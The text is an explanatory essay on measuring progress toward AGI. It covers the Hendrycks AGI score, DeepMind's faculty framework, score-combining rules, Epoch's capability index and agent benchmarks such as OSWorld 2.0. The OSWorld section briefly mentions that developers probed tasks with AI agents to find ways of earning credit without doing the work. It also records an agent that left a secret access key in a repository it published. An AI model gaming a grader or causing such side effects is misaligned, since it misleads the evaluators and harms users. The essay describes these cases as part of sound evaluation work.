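In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd doesn't give a score, but he expects GPT-5.4 to beat GPT-5, especially on memory when it works inside an agentic harness. He highly doubts that it would reach 100%, and guesses that even 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. GPT-6 Astra has no published score under this definition. The 57% score is from 2025 and for a 2025 model, so it doesn't measure the current state of AI.

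### The zero for long-term memory

GPT-5 can repeat a phone number a user typed an hour earlier in the same conversation. The paper counts this as working memory, because the number is still in the text the model is processing. To test storage, the evaluator must open a new session after the system has had other experiences, often 48 hours' or a week's worth.

Four of the ten points are for learning associations. The evaluator might introduce several voices by name and later ask the system whose voice it is hearing, or teach it an arbitrary cipher and then ask for a message in that cipher. Some tasks are ordinary office requests, such as always using the Oxford comma, that the system must keep following without a reminder. Three points are for remembering the gist of a 3,000-word story, a film or last week's conversation, for example. The last three are for exact recall of a limerick, a list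 of words or the layout of a diagram.

Both models scored zero on all of this. Khoja and Hiscott explain that developers freeze a model after training, so it starts every session with the same knowledge. Users can get around this by pasting earlier material into a long conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and fail on work that depends on weeks of accumulated context.

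The rules don't make clear whether notes that a chatbot saves about its users and reads in later sessions count as part of the system or as an external tool. Evaluators have to switch off external tools such as internet search, but the paper also suggests that a future memory could be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. Saved notes fall somewhere between the two. They could easily preserve a preference for the Oxford comma, but written notes alone would be less help in recognising a voice. Evaluators who classify the notes differently could give the same product different scores, which is one reason to be careful with Todd's guess about memory.

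Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the other gaps. They think storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), but not a wholly new approach to AI. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028.

### What the score leaves out, and who does the scoring

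Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skill, whereas the OECD's AI Capability Indicators (2025) rate AI by level in several domains, including robotics. The AGI paper draws this boundary a little inconsistently. A system earns a point for moving a mouse pointer quickly, and it must choose the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, but it does not have to close the suitcase.

"A Definition of AGI" also leaves out economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but the paper objects that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks. A score of 100% would therefore not directly predict that companies were about to replace their staff.

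The definition doesn't include acting autonomously, and Aguilera Briones notes that it also leaves open whether good answers to an evaluator's prompts are enough. A system might produce an excellent travel plan on request and still be unable to spend three days booking the trip.

The paper supplies a specification but no fixed dataset or scoring program. Anyone can go through the tasks by hand, judge whether a system can do them and publish an estimate. The authors see this as a strength because a fixed benchmark covers its subject imperfectly and a company can train on very similar material. A human evaluator can rephrase the questions, invent similar ones or switch to a better test when one appears. Even where the paper names a dataset and a mark, many of the points depend on checks that the system hasn't memorised the answers.

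The drawback is that two honest evaluators may disagree about what counts as natural conversation or a good diagram of an elephant. The paper's answer is that readers can look at a grader's judgement and decide whether it's reasonable. This works for a diagram, but it would be a poor way to settle a forecasting question whose answer depends on the difference between 94% and 95%.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

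Burnell and colleagues published their framework at Google DeepMind in March 2026. They also divide cognition into ten, but only three or four of their headings closely match the other list. Eight are basic faculties:

- perception, or taking in sensory information
- generation, or producing text, speech, movements and computer actions
- attention, or concentrating on what matters
- learning, or gaining knowledge and skill
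- memory, or keeping and recalling information
- reasoning, or drawing valid conclusions
- metacognition, or knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between ideas

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several basic faculties at once.

Both teams worked from research on people, but they would count the same weakness very differently. In their AGI score, Hendrycks and colleagues give planning one point out of 100, while Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind include it in executive functions, one of their ten faculties. Social ability is a separate faculty on the DeepMind list, but the AGI score divides it among reasoning (theory of mind), common sense (empathy) and vision (reading facial expressions). Speed is worth ten points in the AGI score. Burnell and colleagues would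 measure it across all tasks but not make it a faculty, since it depends partly on hardware and the network.

Researchers also disagree about whether some abilities are human. Hendrycks and colleagues award an AI up to three points for producing images and short videos. They acknowledge that an AI does this by direct computation, while a person usually needs tools to draw anything complicated, but they consider it a useful stand-in for imagination. Burnell and colleagues cite native image generation as an example of an ability that AI systems have and people lack.

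Sensory abilities are a problem for both. A deaf professor would lose most of the auditory points, though no one would doubt her general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, and they leave touch and smell out of their detailed taxonomy for now.

Their protocol has three stages. Evaluators first run the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate the faculty, vary in difficulty and format, and stay private so that developers can't train on them. An independent party should audit the tasks and results. Next, a large representative sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators calculate what share of these adults the system beats on each faculty and draw its profile.

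DeepMind's method relies more on a human sample than the AGI score does. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly take a mark such as 86% from an existing study, or choose one themselves, and a system earns the point if it reaches that mark. DeepMind compares a system with people who answered the same questions, so an unexpectedly easy test doesn't make the system look more human than it is. But testing a representative sample on private tasks for ten faculties is expensive, and DeepMind's paper profiles only three hypothetical systems.

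Burnell and colleagues don't set a threshold at which a profile counts as AGI, but they come close to requiring human-level performance in every faculty. In their view, a system that lagged behind people in even one faculty would clearly fail to match the generality of human intelligence. They add that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample of tasks captures everything people can do.

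### A contest to write the missing tests

Burnell and colleagues found good existing benchmarks for some of the framework's faculties, such as perception and problem solving, but large gaps for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks were also public, so a model might score highly because it had seen the answers in training.

DeepMind therefore opened a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Burnell and colleagues announced it on March 17, 2026, and entrants had until April 16 to design tests for those four faculties and for executive functions. Half of the $200,000 prize fund was for the top two entries in each of the five categories, and the other half was for four overall winners. The organisers planned to announce the results on June 1, but a public list of winners is hard to find.

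For example, one contestant's entry, described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (Lothian, 2026), tests executive functions by having a model draw up work rotas. Optimisation software can calculate the best possible rota, so each answer gets a score from 0 to 100 instead of a pass or fail. The smallest rotas have 105 places to fill and the largest 3,360. Across all the models tested, the average score fell from 81.5 on small rotas to 58.3 on medium and 28.6 on large ones.

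Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with an average of 84.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth with 63.1. Claude beat the second- and third-placed models on the large rotas, so the ranking depends on how much weight those rotas get.

A falling curve like this helps show where planning breaks down. But Lothian gives no human scores, and few people could fill 3,360 places well without software, so his results can't show where a model ranks among people. It's also debatable whether the rotas measure only planning, as he intends, or also the ability to keep track of a very long table.

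### Do human factors fit machines?

CHC's factors describe how people differ, and AI systems could differ in other ways. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly remember the plot of a story from last week, so an examiner rarely needs to check. GPT-5 gets full points for mathematics and none for memory storage, a combination that occurs in people mainly after brain damage.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without drawing on research on human tests, which already defines it. Applying that definition to AI means checking whether systems that do well on one test also do well on others.

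For a while, AI models' capabilities were interrelated, much as people's are. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found this in a 2024 analysis that, according to Reynolds, covered 591 nominally distinct models and 12 tests. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the same work for a strong link between capabilities and the computing power used in training. A general factor in AI may therefore arise simply because developers spent more on some models, and those models were better at everything. If many of the 591 models were close variants of one another, the sample was also effectively much smaller.

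Reynolds also reports a principal component analysis of four benchmarks. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between systems as possible, and the second captures as much as possible of what remains. In 2023 and 2024, the first accounted for 92% of the variation, about 15 times as much as the second. Once reasoning models arrived, it accounted for 64%, only 1.8 times as much as the second. The second must therefore have accounted for about 35%, leaving almost nothing for any others, so describing a system's performance on these tests now took two numbers, when one had nearly been enough before.

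Four benchmarks are too few to identify close to ten abilities, and the result depends on which tests and systems were included. Still, the structure changed within a few years because developers adopted a new technique. Psychologists would have little use for CHC theory if the grouping of human abilities changed that quickly.

Both research teams anticipated part of this objection. Hendrycks and colleagues write that fluid reasoning predicts people's results on other mental tests but may not do so for AI. They give it the same 10% weight as every other ability because they don't know which abilities matter most in machines, and they don't treat Raven's matrices as a measure of a system's overall intelligence. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to AI and that AI has some processes people lack. They consider only what a system can accomplish,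 regardless of mechanism.

This is a good but limited reply. If AGI means matching people, a list of what people can do is the right place to start, even if machines organise the same abilities differently, because testing whether a machine can do something doesn't require a theory of how it does it. But Hendrycks and colleagues also compare intelligence to an engine's horsepower and conclude that an artificial mind's weakest parts constrain the whole. That is a claim about how AI abilities work together, and the list alone can't support it.

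The reply also doesn't justify inferring an ability from a sample task. A short test can stand in for a broad ability in people because decades of data show that those who pass it can usually do many similar things. Khoja and Hiscott describe an experiment in which an engineer enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic. The models did much worse, though people would hardly have noticed the difference. Reynolds mentions a comparison in which language models' scores on human psychological questionnaires didn't predict their rankings on matching practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the rankings ran in opposite directions. This comparison measured attitudes rather than abilities, so it doesn't refute the AGI score, but it shows that a test can lose its meaning when a machine takes it.

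Hendrycks and colleagues advise rephrasing questions, and Burnell and colleagues use several formats for every faculty. Together, these methods would catch some of these failures. Neither team has yet shown that its ten headings correspond to ten distinct abilities in AI systems. Showing this would require results from many systems on a full set of tests, and the AGI paper has results from two systems.

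## Combining the components into one number

GPT-5's total depends on how its ten ability scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues took the ordinary average and got 57%. Stricter ways of combining the same scores give a much lower total, in some cases zero.

### One formula for several averages

The ordinary average belongs to a family called generalized means. For n scores x₁ to xₙ and an exponent p, the formula is:

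Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The power mean raises every score to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root to return to the original units. If p is 1, the powers and the root change nothing, so the result is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. If p is −1, the formula averages the reciprocals of the scores and takes the reciprocal of that average, which gives the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of all n scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

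The lower the exponent, the less a high score can make up for a low one. In an example from the OECD's handbook on composite indicators, one imaginary country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are about 2.1 and 6. According to the handbook, a geometric mean gives a country more reason to work on its weakest area, because a point gained there raises the overall score most.

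GPT-5's percentage scores, in the order of the earlier table, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The zero is for long-term memory storage. The last column below shows what would happen if a future version scored 30 for storage and its other scores stayed the same.

| Rule | Exponent | GPT-5 | With storage at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 54 |
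| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0 | 49 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0 | 30 |

Better memory adds three points to the arithmetic mean and 54 to the geometric mean. Raising the storage score from 0 to 1 would be enough to lift the geometric mean to 39, so a system that could remember almost nothing would get most of the credit for having a memory.

The stricter rules also depend heavily on how finely someone divides the mind into abilities. Merging memory storage and retrieval into one ability turns GPT-5's scores of 0 and 40 into a single score of 20, which raises the arithmetic mean only from 57 to 61 but the geometric mean from 0 to 54. Anyone who prefers a strict rule because it exposes weaknesses must therefore be very confident in the list of components, probably more confident than the current evidence on AI abilities justifies.

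### Averaging over the exponents

Fares Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which first appeared in October 2025, calculates the generalized mean for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results, instead of picking one exponent. Fourati argues that weak abilities should lower the composite sharply because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning relies on working memory, for example, and a complex machine often can't do more than its weakest part allows. But he considers the minimum score too crude a measure, since it changes only when the weakest ability does. If a system scores the same on every ability, the generalized mean equals that score at every exponent, and so does the composite.

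GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7% on this measure, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's total for GPT-5 is one point above the 57% used here.) He also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. A profile with a zero in it would normally have a geometric mean of zero. The 16% depends on his replacing every zero with 0.000001, which he says can be viewed as a minimal detectable competence.

We can check how much that constant matters by recalculating both measures on the 57% profile, with scores as fractions between 0 and 1.

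| Value put in place of zero | Geometric mean | Average over exponents −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 31% | 28% |
| 0.000001 | 15% | 23% |
| 0.000000000001 | 4% | 22% |

The geometric mean roughly halves each time the constant becomes a thousand times smaller, because the tenth root of 1,000 is almost exactly 2. No memory test could distinguish a competence of one millionth from one of a trillionth, so the 16% is not a useful measurement of GPT-5. The result also depends on the units. Fourati's 16% fits only scores from 0 to 1, but his printed formula uses scores from 0 to 100, which would give about 10% with the same constant.

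The constant also affects another of his results. He recalculates each of the ten abilities as a geometric mean of its parts and finds that GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%, which he takes as a sign that the original scores are inflated. The only zero in the reasoning score is for the card-sorting test, worth one point out of ten. With a constant of 0.001 the result would be 38%, and with a trillionth it would be 5%.

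His main measure is much less sensitive to the constant. GPT-5's score stays at about 22% however small the constant gets. Because the profile contains a zero, every exponent below 0 gives a result close to zero, so the measure is roughly half the average over the positive exponents, where the constant hardly matters.

The score also depends heavily on the chosen range of exponents. Averaging from 0 to 1 rather than −1 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 45% instead of 23%. Fourati defends −1 to 1 as a moderate range that penalises imbalance without becoming degenerate. That is reasonable, but so is a range that stops at the geometric mean (exponent 0). A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and a zero in the tenth would average 90% but get about 38% on his measure. That might be about right for a colleague who forgets everything overnight, but harsh for a service that answers one-off questions.

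The measure is also as sensitive as the geometric mean to the list of abilities. Merging storage and retrieval into one ability raises GPT-5's score from 23% to about 54%, and so does raising its storage score from 0 to 30.

Fourati offers some outside support for the lower numbers. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, which is closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard collection of reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence, because a system's percentage on a test depends on how hard the designers made the questions, and easier puzzles could have produced scores closer to 58%.

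### How a ranking changes with the rule

To show that the method works without a theory of human abilities, Fourati applied it to 17 benchmarks that Google DeepMind had published for four models. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67%. The published scores also make it possible to try other rules on the same data. These are recalculated totals, in per cent:

| Rule | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
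|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 17 | 71.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.2 |
| Geometric mean | 67.3 | 39.7 | 42.3 | 36.2 |
| Half the weight on software tests | 72.0 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 49.8 |
| Average after Min-Max rescaling | 99.7 | 44.0 | 19.4 | 22.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first under every combining rule because it leads on 16 of the 17 benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks second, third or last, depending on the rule.

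Four of the 17 benchmarks test work with software: finding things on a screen, using a command line, repairing code, and using tools to help a customer. The other thirteen consist mostly of questions. If all 17 benchmarks are weighted equally, the software tests make up 24% of the total. A designer who thinks that doing things and answering questions deserve equal weight would give them half. Both choices are easy to defend, but GPT-5.1 wins under the first and Claude under the second. Claude overtakes GPT-5.1 once the software tests carry about 37% of the weight.

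Adding a test can have the same effect as changing a weight. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests finding things on a screen, GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude scored 36.2%. If the collection included one more test with the same results, Claude would overtake GPT-5.1 on the plain average by 0.2 points. A designer might well add such a test for a good reason, such as covering a second kind of screen. This problem is more serious for broad collections, where models' strengths differ from test to test, than for collections where every test ranks the models the same way.

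The last row of the table uses the Min-Max method, which sets the worst of the four models on each benchmark to 0 and the best to 100. This stretches small differences on tests where all the models do well. On Global PIQA, a test of everyday reasoning in many languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude by 91.5% to 90.1%. Rescaling turns that 1.4-point lead into 42 points. Claude was last or joint last on eleven benchmarks, often by very little, so it falls behind Gemini 2.5 Pro overall.

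This rescaling also makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, Claude got 1.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.5%. After rescaling, they are five points apart if Gemini 3 Pro's 23.4% is the top of the range, and 100 points apart if Gemini 3 Pro is removed.

One could rescale against fixed human scores instead, which would solve this particular problem. It would still leave the weights to the designer.

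### The Epoch Capabilities Index

All of these rules need a score for every system on every test, but real score tables have many gaps. Labs stop using old benchmarks once models score close to 100%, so GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may have very few tests in common.

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, deals with this by estimating how hard the tests are at the same time as it estimates how good the models are. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, a collaboration between Epoch and Google DeepMind. Every model gets one number for its capability. Every benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, connects them:

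predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. One far below it should score close to 0%, and one far above it close to 100%. In between, the score rises with capability, and the slope determines how quickly.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, explains that the slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If a thousand questions are roughly equally hard, models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all within a narrow range of capability. The test is then very precise inside that range and useless outside it. Questions of very different difficulty cover a wider range, but the results are noisier because there are few questions at each level.

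Epoch's method resembles the Elo system in chess, where beating a strong player counts for more than beating a weak one. It also closely resembles item response theory, which examiners use to estimate people's ability from their answers to individual questions. It uses the total score on each benchmark instead, because many developers don't publish answers question by question.

### A prediction worked by hand

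Epoch AI's *interpreting eci* lists models' ECI scores alongside their scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of difficult school math competition problems. GPT-4.1 has an ECI of 136.25 and scored 38%. The small reasoning model o4-mini, at its high setting, has an ECI of 143.53 and scored 82%. Two models are enough to roughly estimate the benchmark's slope and difficulty.

Converting each score s to ln(s / (1 − s)) turns the S-curve into a straight line and gives −0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 1.52 for o4-mini. The difference is 2.01 over 7.28 ECI points, so the slope is about 0.276. GPT-4.1 is 0.49 below the midpoint, or 1.8 ECI points at that slope, so the difficulty is about 138.

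Claude Opus 4.1, when allowed to reason at length, has an ECI of 140.63. This is 2.63 points above the difficulty, so the curve predicts a score of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.276 × 2.63)), or 67%. The model actually scored 69%.

The method is less accurate for two models that share an ECI of 138.07. The curve predicts a score of 50% for both, but Grok 3 scored 56% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored 36%. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 78% and had an ECI of 142.5, so its capability can't be given as a single number without specifying the reasoning setting.

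The same curve predicts a score above 99.9% for a model with an ECI of 166. This benchmark separated the models of 2025 well, but it would provide almost no information about the best models of late 2026.

### How Epoch fits everything at once

The worked example took the models' capabilities from Epoch, which has to estimate them along with the difficulties and slopes because none are known at the start. Epoch's program first sets every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1. It then compares the predicted scores with the real ones and adjusts all the numbers together to minimize the squared errors plus a small penalty for extreme values. This takes a few seconds on a computer.

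Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have had 6,802 scores, so about four fifths of it was empty. The fit still works because different models took some of the same tests. Suppose an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one. Their results on the medium test put both models on the same scale, which shows how much harder the hard test is than the easy one. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks in the index.

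The data alone can't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the differences between them matter, and neither does doubling all of these numbers and halving every slope. The paper sets the zero point and the unit by giving WinoGrande, the data set of ambiguous pronouns that the Metaculus question mentions, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so their predicted WinoGrande scores are 83% and 93%.

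For the public index, Epoch AI shifts and stretches the scale again so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the paper's scale equals roughly 24 ECI points.

Missing scores may cause bias, because developers choose which results to publish. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish them whether or not they make the developer look good. It also requires at least four benchmark scores for each model, but four is not many, and two models may have scores from very different sets of benchmarks.

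GPT-5 scored higher at its high reasoning setting than at its medium setting on both mathematics benchmarks that Epoch lists (91% to 87% and 27% to 25%), yet its ECI was slightly lower at the high setting (149.63) than at the medium one (150). The ECI difference probably comes from other tests or from noise, and it is too small to base an argument on.

To look for signs that labs were training for particular benchmarks, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose results frontier labs had published with benchmarks that no frontier lab had reported. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two and a half months of progress at the paper's average rate. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

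### How certain are the values?

The original error bars came from a sensitivity check. Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability away from its best-fit value until the overall error had grown by 5%, and drew the bar to that point. The bar shows how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but it has no probability attached, so we can't read it as a 95% interval.

They also repeated the fit 100 times with random sets of benchmarks removed. The yearly gain at the frontier had a median of 0.54 units and was mostly between 0.43 and 0.64. Using another benchmark as the anchor made little difference, and a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the data about as well as the S-curve. These results are reassuring about the rankings, but less so about Epoch AI's view that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The equal steps come from the assumed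 curve, and the data don't clearly favour that curve over a line.

Difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the results show that a test is hard but reveal little about how hard it is. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

Epoch has since adopted a Bayesian method for the ECI, which estimates a range of plausible values for each quantity from the data and some starting assumptions (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). This gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

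The ECI is sensitive to how perfect scores are handled, according to Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A logistic curve never quite reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply unlimited capability, and whoever calculates the index has to replace it with a slightly lower one. On the mathematics benchmark from the worked example, counting a perfect score as 99% would put the model at about 155, and counting it as 99.9% would put it at about 163. Other benchmarks would pull the estimates closer together in the full index, so the real effect should be smaller. This is the same difficulty that Fourati had with zeros, and it gets worse as models saturate more tests.

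The scale can show changes in the speed of progress, though with some false alarms. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 (0.69 units a year) as before (0.35). When they ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

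### The frontier in late 2026

After its release, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 162. On November 11, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Fable 5.2 seems to be ahead by a margin that looks large next to the gaps between the earlier leaders, but it would be risky to subtract the two figures and say the frontier moved by eight points. Epoch AI refits all models together whenever it adds data, so even old models' values can shift, and the two figures may come from different versions of the method.

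Epoch also publishes separate values for mathematics and software engineering. These use the same scale, so a model with a mathematics value of 160 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics, a record at the time, and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Although Astra had the highest general ECI, a programmer would still have had a reason to choose Fable 5.1.

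### What one dimension leaves out

The index is based on the assumption that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true, but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. It worked quite well, with predictions that accounted on average for about 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. They also mention Greg Burnham's separate analysis of nearly the same data, in which two dimensions explained most of the variation. One was close to general capability, and the other, which he called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

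Some of the errors follow this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where a model must work out where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A single number hides these differences because the index is compensatory, meaning that strong results on some tests can offset weak results on others. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very good at its speciality.

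A fitted scale also leaves out any ability that nobody has tested, which matters more for measuring AGI. None of the 38 benchmarks in the paper needs a robot, and none tests whether a model remembers a conversation from the previous week. The ordinary average includes GPT-5's zero for memory storage, which lowers its score by ten points. That zero doesn't affect the ECI, so a model could gain 20 ECI points without learning to remember anything.

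Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any questions. Their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The program therefore finds the direction in which models differ most on the tests people happened to build, which may not be the direction that leads to general intelligence.

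### Why the scale has no AGI point

The ECI has no maximum, unlike a scale from 0% to 100%, where the top is known even if people disagree about what it means. The ECI's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch could have set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0 and GPT-5 to 1 without changing any prediction.

Putting people on the scale would be a poor remedy, because a single score would describe many of them badly. Suppose an ordinary adult gets 90% on WinoGrande and 2% on the competition mathematics from the worked example. Her WinoGrande result would place her at about 139 and her mathematics result at about 124, a gap larger than a year of progress at the frontier. The program could find a compromise between the two, but it would fit neither result well. AI models fit on one scale fairly well because most of them get better at these tests in roughly the same order. People don't follow that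 order, since many find pronoun questions easy but can't solve competition problems at any age.

Another possibility is to translate the scale into task length, which has a plain meaning. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with time horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete, and found a close relationship (R² = 0.85). When the index launched, five ECI points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon. Someone could therefore choose a task length that seems long enough for AGI and read off the matching ECI. That number would look precise, but its meaning would depend entirely on the chosen length, and the underlying time horizons are for software tasks.

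A forecaster could still ask, "When will a model reach an ECI of 200?" That would be far easier to resolve than an argument about what "general" means. But the question would have to name the version of the index, because otherwise an unchanged model just below 200 could pass it when Epoch added a benchmark.

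## Suites of tasks for autonomous agents

Designers of an agentic suite must decide which tools a system gets, when to stop it and how much credit to give for an unfinished task. These decisions can change a score by tens of percentage points even when the model stays the same.

### An expense claim, from writing to grading

OSWorld 2.0 (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) is a suite of 108 tasks on a computer desktop. In one, the agent has to file a claim for travel expenses.

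A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from tutorials, manuals and the software itself, took ideas from Reddit discussions and their own jobs, and had a second annotator check every draft. The lab also interviewed practitioners, which produced good tasks but was expensive, and sent out questionnaires, which produced few usable tasks. Tasks proposed by a language model tended to combine unrelated operations or leave loopholes in the grading.

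The annotators then built an environment for each task. Live websites change their layout and block bots, so the lab hosts 31 imitation sites and controls what is on them. In the expenses task, the company's guidelines are already open when the agent starts. The receipts and e-tickets are in a mailbox, the charges are on a bank's website, and some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier report. While the agent is working, an email arrives that changes the task. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, played by a second language model that has a limited set of facts.

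The harness sends the model screenshots and passes the model's clicks and keystrokes to the desktop. A model gets 500 steps in the main runs. Each step is a single action in one setting and can include several actions in another. With several actions allowed per step, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks, up from 18.5%, in about half as many steps. This setting cost roughly $72 per task, so one pass through the suite costs about $7,800.

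After the run, the grader inspects the final state of the environment. Each task has 27 checkpoints on average, and their order doesn't matter, so an agent can take any route to the right result. Programs make most of the checks. A language model decides the rest by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email suits its context. These questions account for 11.5% of the total score. Before release, two people completed each task, and several AI agents attempted it so that the lab could look for ways to earn credit without doing the work.

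Checking only the final state can miss damage done along the way. In another task, an agent published a code repository as the user asked, but left a secret access key in it. The lab audits such side effects in separate safety reports for some tasks.

Other teams can also change the model that judges the open-ended checks and plays the user. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses the same Qwen model for both roles and for the task itself, and its harness adds a command line to the mouse and keyboard. Its results therefore aren't directly comparable with the lab's, even on identical tasks.

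### Full completion and partial credit

Every OSWorld 2.0 task ends with a score between 0 and 1, and there are two ways to turn 108 such scores into a total:

partial score = average of all task scores

completion rate = share of tasks with a score of exactly 1

The completion rate is conjunctive within a task, since an agent that misses one checkpoint gets no credit for the task, but compensatory across tasks. The best run in the launch paper, by Claude Opus 4.8, had a completion rate of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%.

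These two numbers also show how far the model got on the tasks it failed. The completed tasks contributed 20.6 points to the partial score, so the other 34.2 came from the 79.4% of tasks it didn't finish, an average of 43% on each. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks and had a partial score of 49.5%, which means it averaged 42% on its unfinished tasks. The two models got about equally far on the tasks they failed, and Claude's advantage came from finishing more tasks.

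An agent can be good at individual steps and still complete few tasks. If it had a 95% chance of passing each of a task's 27 checkpoints, and its errors were independent, it would average 95% on the partial score but complete only 25% of tasks. For someone who wants to hand over expense claims without checking them, the completion rate matters more, because a claim for the wrong amount may be worse than no claim. For a video edit that a person will finish anyway, the partial score is closer to the value of the agent's work.

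In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% for Astra, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 65.7%. These are partial scores on a later release of the suite, using a subset of tasks that work without internet access. The gap between 72.6% and 20.6% therefore reflects different models, tasks and scoring rules. The launch paper's 54.8% is a closer but still imperfect comparison.

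OpenAI's table doesn't give a completion rate for Astra. If Astra also averaged 43% on the tasks it failed, it completed about 52% of them all. If it averaged 60% on the failed tasks, it completed about 32%. Either rate would be a large improvement on 20.6%, but an employer might treat them very differently.

Agents also do worse on longer tasks. In the launch paper, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of the models plotted completed any task longer than 163 minutes. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. The median task takes a person about two minutes in the first version of OSWorld, compared with 1.6 hours in the second. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a verified edition of the first version, so a suite of short tasks could make desktop work look nearly solved while the same model failed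 four out of five long tasks.

### Other suites and what they count

GAIA, an early suite from 2023, consists of questions that an assistant needs tools to answer. A program compares each answer with a stored one. Later suites test finished work instead, such as updated records in a business system or a file that a client would pay for. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the designs of several suites. The table below combines its figures with those of other developers and with OpenAI's scores for Astra.

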